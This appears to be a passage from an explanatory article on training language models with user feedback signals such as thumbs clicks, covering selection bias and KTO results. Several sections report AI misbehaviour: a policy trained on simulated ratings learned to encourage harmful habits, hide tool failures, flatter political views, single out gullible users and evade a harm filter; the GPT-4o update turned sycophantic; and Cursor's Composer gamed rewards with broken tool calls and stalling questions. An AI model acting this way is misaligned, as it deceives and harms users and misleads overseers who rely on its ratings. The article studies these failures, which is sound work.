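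Training with KTO on WildChat labels clearly improved Mistral, which started with very low scores, but barely changed Vicuna on MT-Bench and made it slightly worse on WildBench. The last three rows are not a fair comparison with KTO, because GPT-4o-mini was stronger than the models that wrote most of the original responses. They do test whether prompts whose responses drew complaints are especially useful, and on WildBench randomly chosen prompts worked at least as well.

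Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation hides the value of feedback. They inserted known errors into good answers and asked two models to revise them, with or without simulated feedback. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. Yet when a stronger model compared Gemini's two revisions, it rated the one written without feedback better in 37.8% of cases and the one written with feedback better in 27.2%, with the rest ties.

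The same pattern appeared with real feedback. When only the revision written with feedback addressed the complaint, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The evidence is weaker here because people and the automatic test often disagreed about whether a revision addressed the complaint (kappa 0.24). The test also gave an advantage to revisions written with feedback, because it checked for the change the feedback requested.

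Most of this feedback contained far more information than a thumbs-down. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues told the models only that something was wrong, the share of errors fixed rose by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen, about a third of the gain from feedback that explained the solution. They revised individual answers without training a model, so the experiment does not overturn the mixed KTO results.

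They also found that only 48% of the mined negative feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, a bad label would teach the policy to avoid a good answer. Newer methods use the content of the follow-up message instead. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) rewrite unsatisfactory responses to match what the user asked for next, and also train a reward model that uses the user's history. They report better personalisation and instruction-following. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) likewise proposes learning directly from users' replies, without separate labels.

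### When a policy can influence its ratings

The errors discussed so far exist before training starts. If a developer repeatedly collects ratings and retrains the model on them, the model can also learn to influence the ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on ratings from simulated users.

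In each round, the current policy held conversations with language models playing the users, which rated its responses from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations good and the bottom sixteenth bad, ran KTO for one pass, and repeated the process with the new policy. The training data were therefore on-policy at the start of each round. There were four kinds of conversation:

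| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree, even with extreme views |

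The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except for some about advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Harmful behaviour also increased when Williams and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

They then made only some therapy users "gameable", meaning that these users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. It could distinguish them because the prompt included a profile of the user. Encouraging harmful behaviour in everyone would have lowered the average rating, but doing so only with the 2% raised it.

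The way the experiment assigned labels may have increased the influence of gameable users. If the top 6.25% of conversations were selected from a single pool, as in the paper's pseudocode, and gameable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could supply nearly a third of the good labels.

The profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the policy also learned to target them without these descriptions. In another version, where half of the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, it learned to do so even faster. When both groups began with identical messages and profiles, the policy had to tell them apart during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

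Two kinds of safeguard were only partly effective. The first was to mix in human preference data about safety, split into good and bad labels. Even when this data made up 75% of the training set, the therapy model remained harmful but scored better on standard safety benchmarks, so the safeguard could give developers false confidence. Even without this data, training often left benchmark scores for flattery and toxicity unchanged, and when 2% of users were gameable, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original.

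The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one that kept the flagged responses as undesired examples, but none worked best in every setting. In therapy and politics, the filter removed most openly harmful responses, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones. In booking, the policy stopped falsely claiming success and instead persuaded users not to book, which was harder for the filter to detect.

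The experiment shows that KTO can produce this behaviour when ratings reward it, but not how often it would happen in a real product. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, a user who chose the harmful action always had a good experience, an assumption that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. One conversation in eight received a label, compared with one message in a thousand for Meta's hearts. Language models may also reward different things than people do. Williams and colleagues did not test real users because of cost and ethical problems, but they cite a separate study in which reinforcement learning made models better at misleading human annotators.

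### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives several possible causes for a model update's sycophancy. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the problem.

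A newsletter article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, reports that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically thumbs clicks. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, did say that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback", but the company's fuller account names thumbs data as one of several contributors. OpenAI has not published a test that removes only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed.

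Meta's experiment illustrates how an added signal can weaken an existing one. Without hearts, helpfulness made up 70% of the total reward weight. Adding hearts with a weight of 0.3 raised the total from 1.0 to 1.3 and reduced helpfulness's share to 54%, even though its weight was unchanged.

OpenAI's small live tests did not reveal the problem, because users seemed to like the new version. Those tests also measured thumbs clicks, so users' preference for flattery could improve the test results as well as the training reward. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

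### Signals from use instead of clicks

A product can avoid the shortage of clicks by recording what users do. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes training its coding model, Composer, on live user interactions. In live tests, the trained model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These signals depend less on who chooses to click, and keeping an edit suggests the user found it good enough.

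Cursor also warns that a model can exploit any flaw in the way a live system collects data and converts it into rewards. According to a summary of Cursor's post on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Composer learned to produce broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to ask unnecessary questions that postponed edits. As with the goodbyes in Meta's test, the measured result improved but users didn't get better help.

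### Errors that more labels can and cannot remove

Users who rate responses may differ from those who don't. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), most ratings come from very satisfied or very dissatisfied users, and the average rating can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from the true quality.

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but only 1% of satisfied users rate the answer, compared with 4% of dissatisfied users. A thousand answers then get eight thumbs-up and eight thumbs-down, so satisfaction appears to be 50%. A million answers get 8,000 of each. The standard error falls from 12.5 percentage points to 0.4, but the estimate is still 30 points too low.

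For a response that satisfies a share q of users, let a and b be the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users click. The odds that a label is good are

$$\frac{P(\text{good label})}{P(\text{bad label})} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If a/b is the same for every response, the labels still rank responses correctly, and a developer can correct the odds with one weight. In the example a/b is 1/4, so a developer using KTO would have to set λ_D to four times λ_U. But the two labels are equally common, so the usual rule of balancing the total weight on each label would leave λ_D and λ_U equal or raise λ_D by up to a third. With equal weights, KTO would initially lower the probability of an answer that satisfies 75% of users, because only 43% of its labels would be good.

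The clicks alone are not enough to determine a/b. The same 16 labels could come from a product that satisfies half of its users, each of whom clicks 1.6% of the time. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* estimates the bias separately for each topic, using assumptions about how often each kind of click occurs. In 50 trials with simulated feedback, its 95% intervals always contained the true value, but this does not show whether the assumptions hold for real users.

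A single weight also fails when a/b depends on the response, for example because people use hearts to say goodbye. BCO's prompt weights can correct for differences between topics, but not for differences between two answers to the same prompt.

A thumbs-down causes a similar problem, because users may be reacting to the answer, a refusal or the product. If an outage makes people click thumbs-down at random, the bad labels fall on good and bad answers alike, and more data will average them out. But if users give slow responses a thumbs-down, longer answers get more bad labels. In the booking experiment, simulated users gave low ratings when the assistant admitted that the tool had failed, and more such ratings would only have strengthened the incentive to hide the failure.

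Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere, but Meta's classifier still penalised appropriate refusals. These results are compatible because Meta labelled every message without a heart 0, so a refusal could score badly even if nobody complained about it.

| Source of error | Effect of more labels | Possible remedy |
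|---|---|---|
| Accidental clicks | Average out if they are random | More labels |
| Different tastes | Settle on the average taste of those who click | Personalisation |
| Dissatisfied users click more often | Remains | One weight, if the ratio of click rates is constant and known |
| Click rates differ by topic | Remains | Weights for each topic |
| Clicks about speed, refusals or failed tools | Remain if they depend on the response | Separate reasons for each click |
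| Users like flattery or cannot see a mistake | Remains | Independent checks of the answer |
| The policy influences its raters | Can grow with each round of training | Checks on conversations from training |

KTO's resistance to contradictory labels may help with accidental clicks, but it offers little protection against a bias that users share, because the biased labels all push the policy in the same direction.

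Flattery is difficult to correct because ratings could favour it even if every user rated honestly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs data from real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Where there were signs that the distortion had occurred, the share was well below average for value judgments and actions, but still above average for beliefs. This may be because people who have come to believe something false do not know it is false, and so see no reason to complain.

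Developers could measure some of the other biases by asking annotators to judge a random sample of answers, including ones that no user rated. This would show how satisfaction relates to clicking and whether that relationship varies by topic or type of response. It would also add back some of the annotation cost that user labels are supposed to save.
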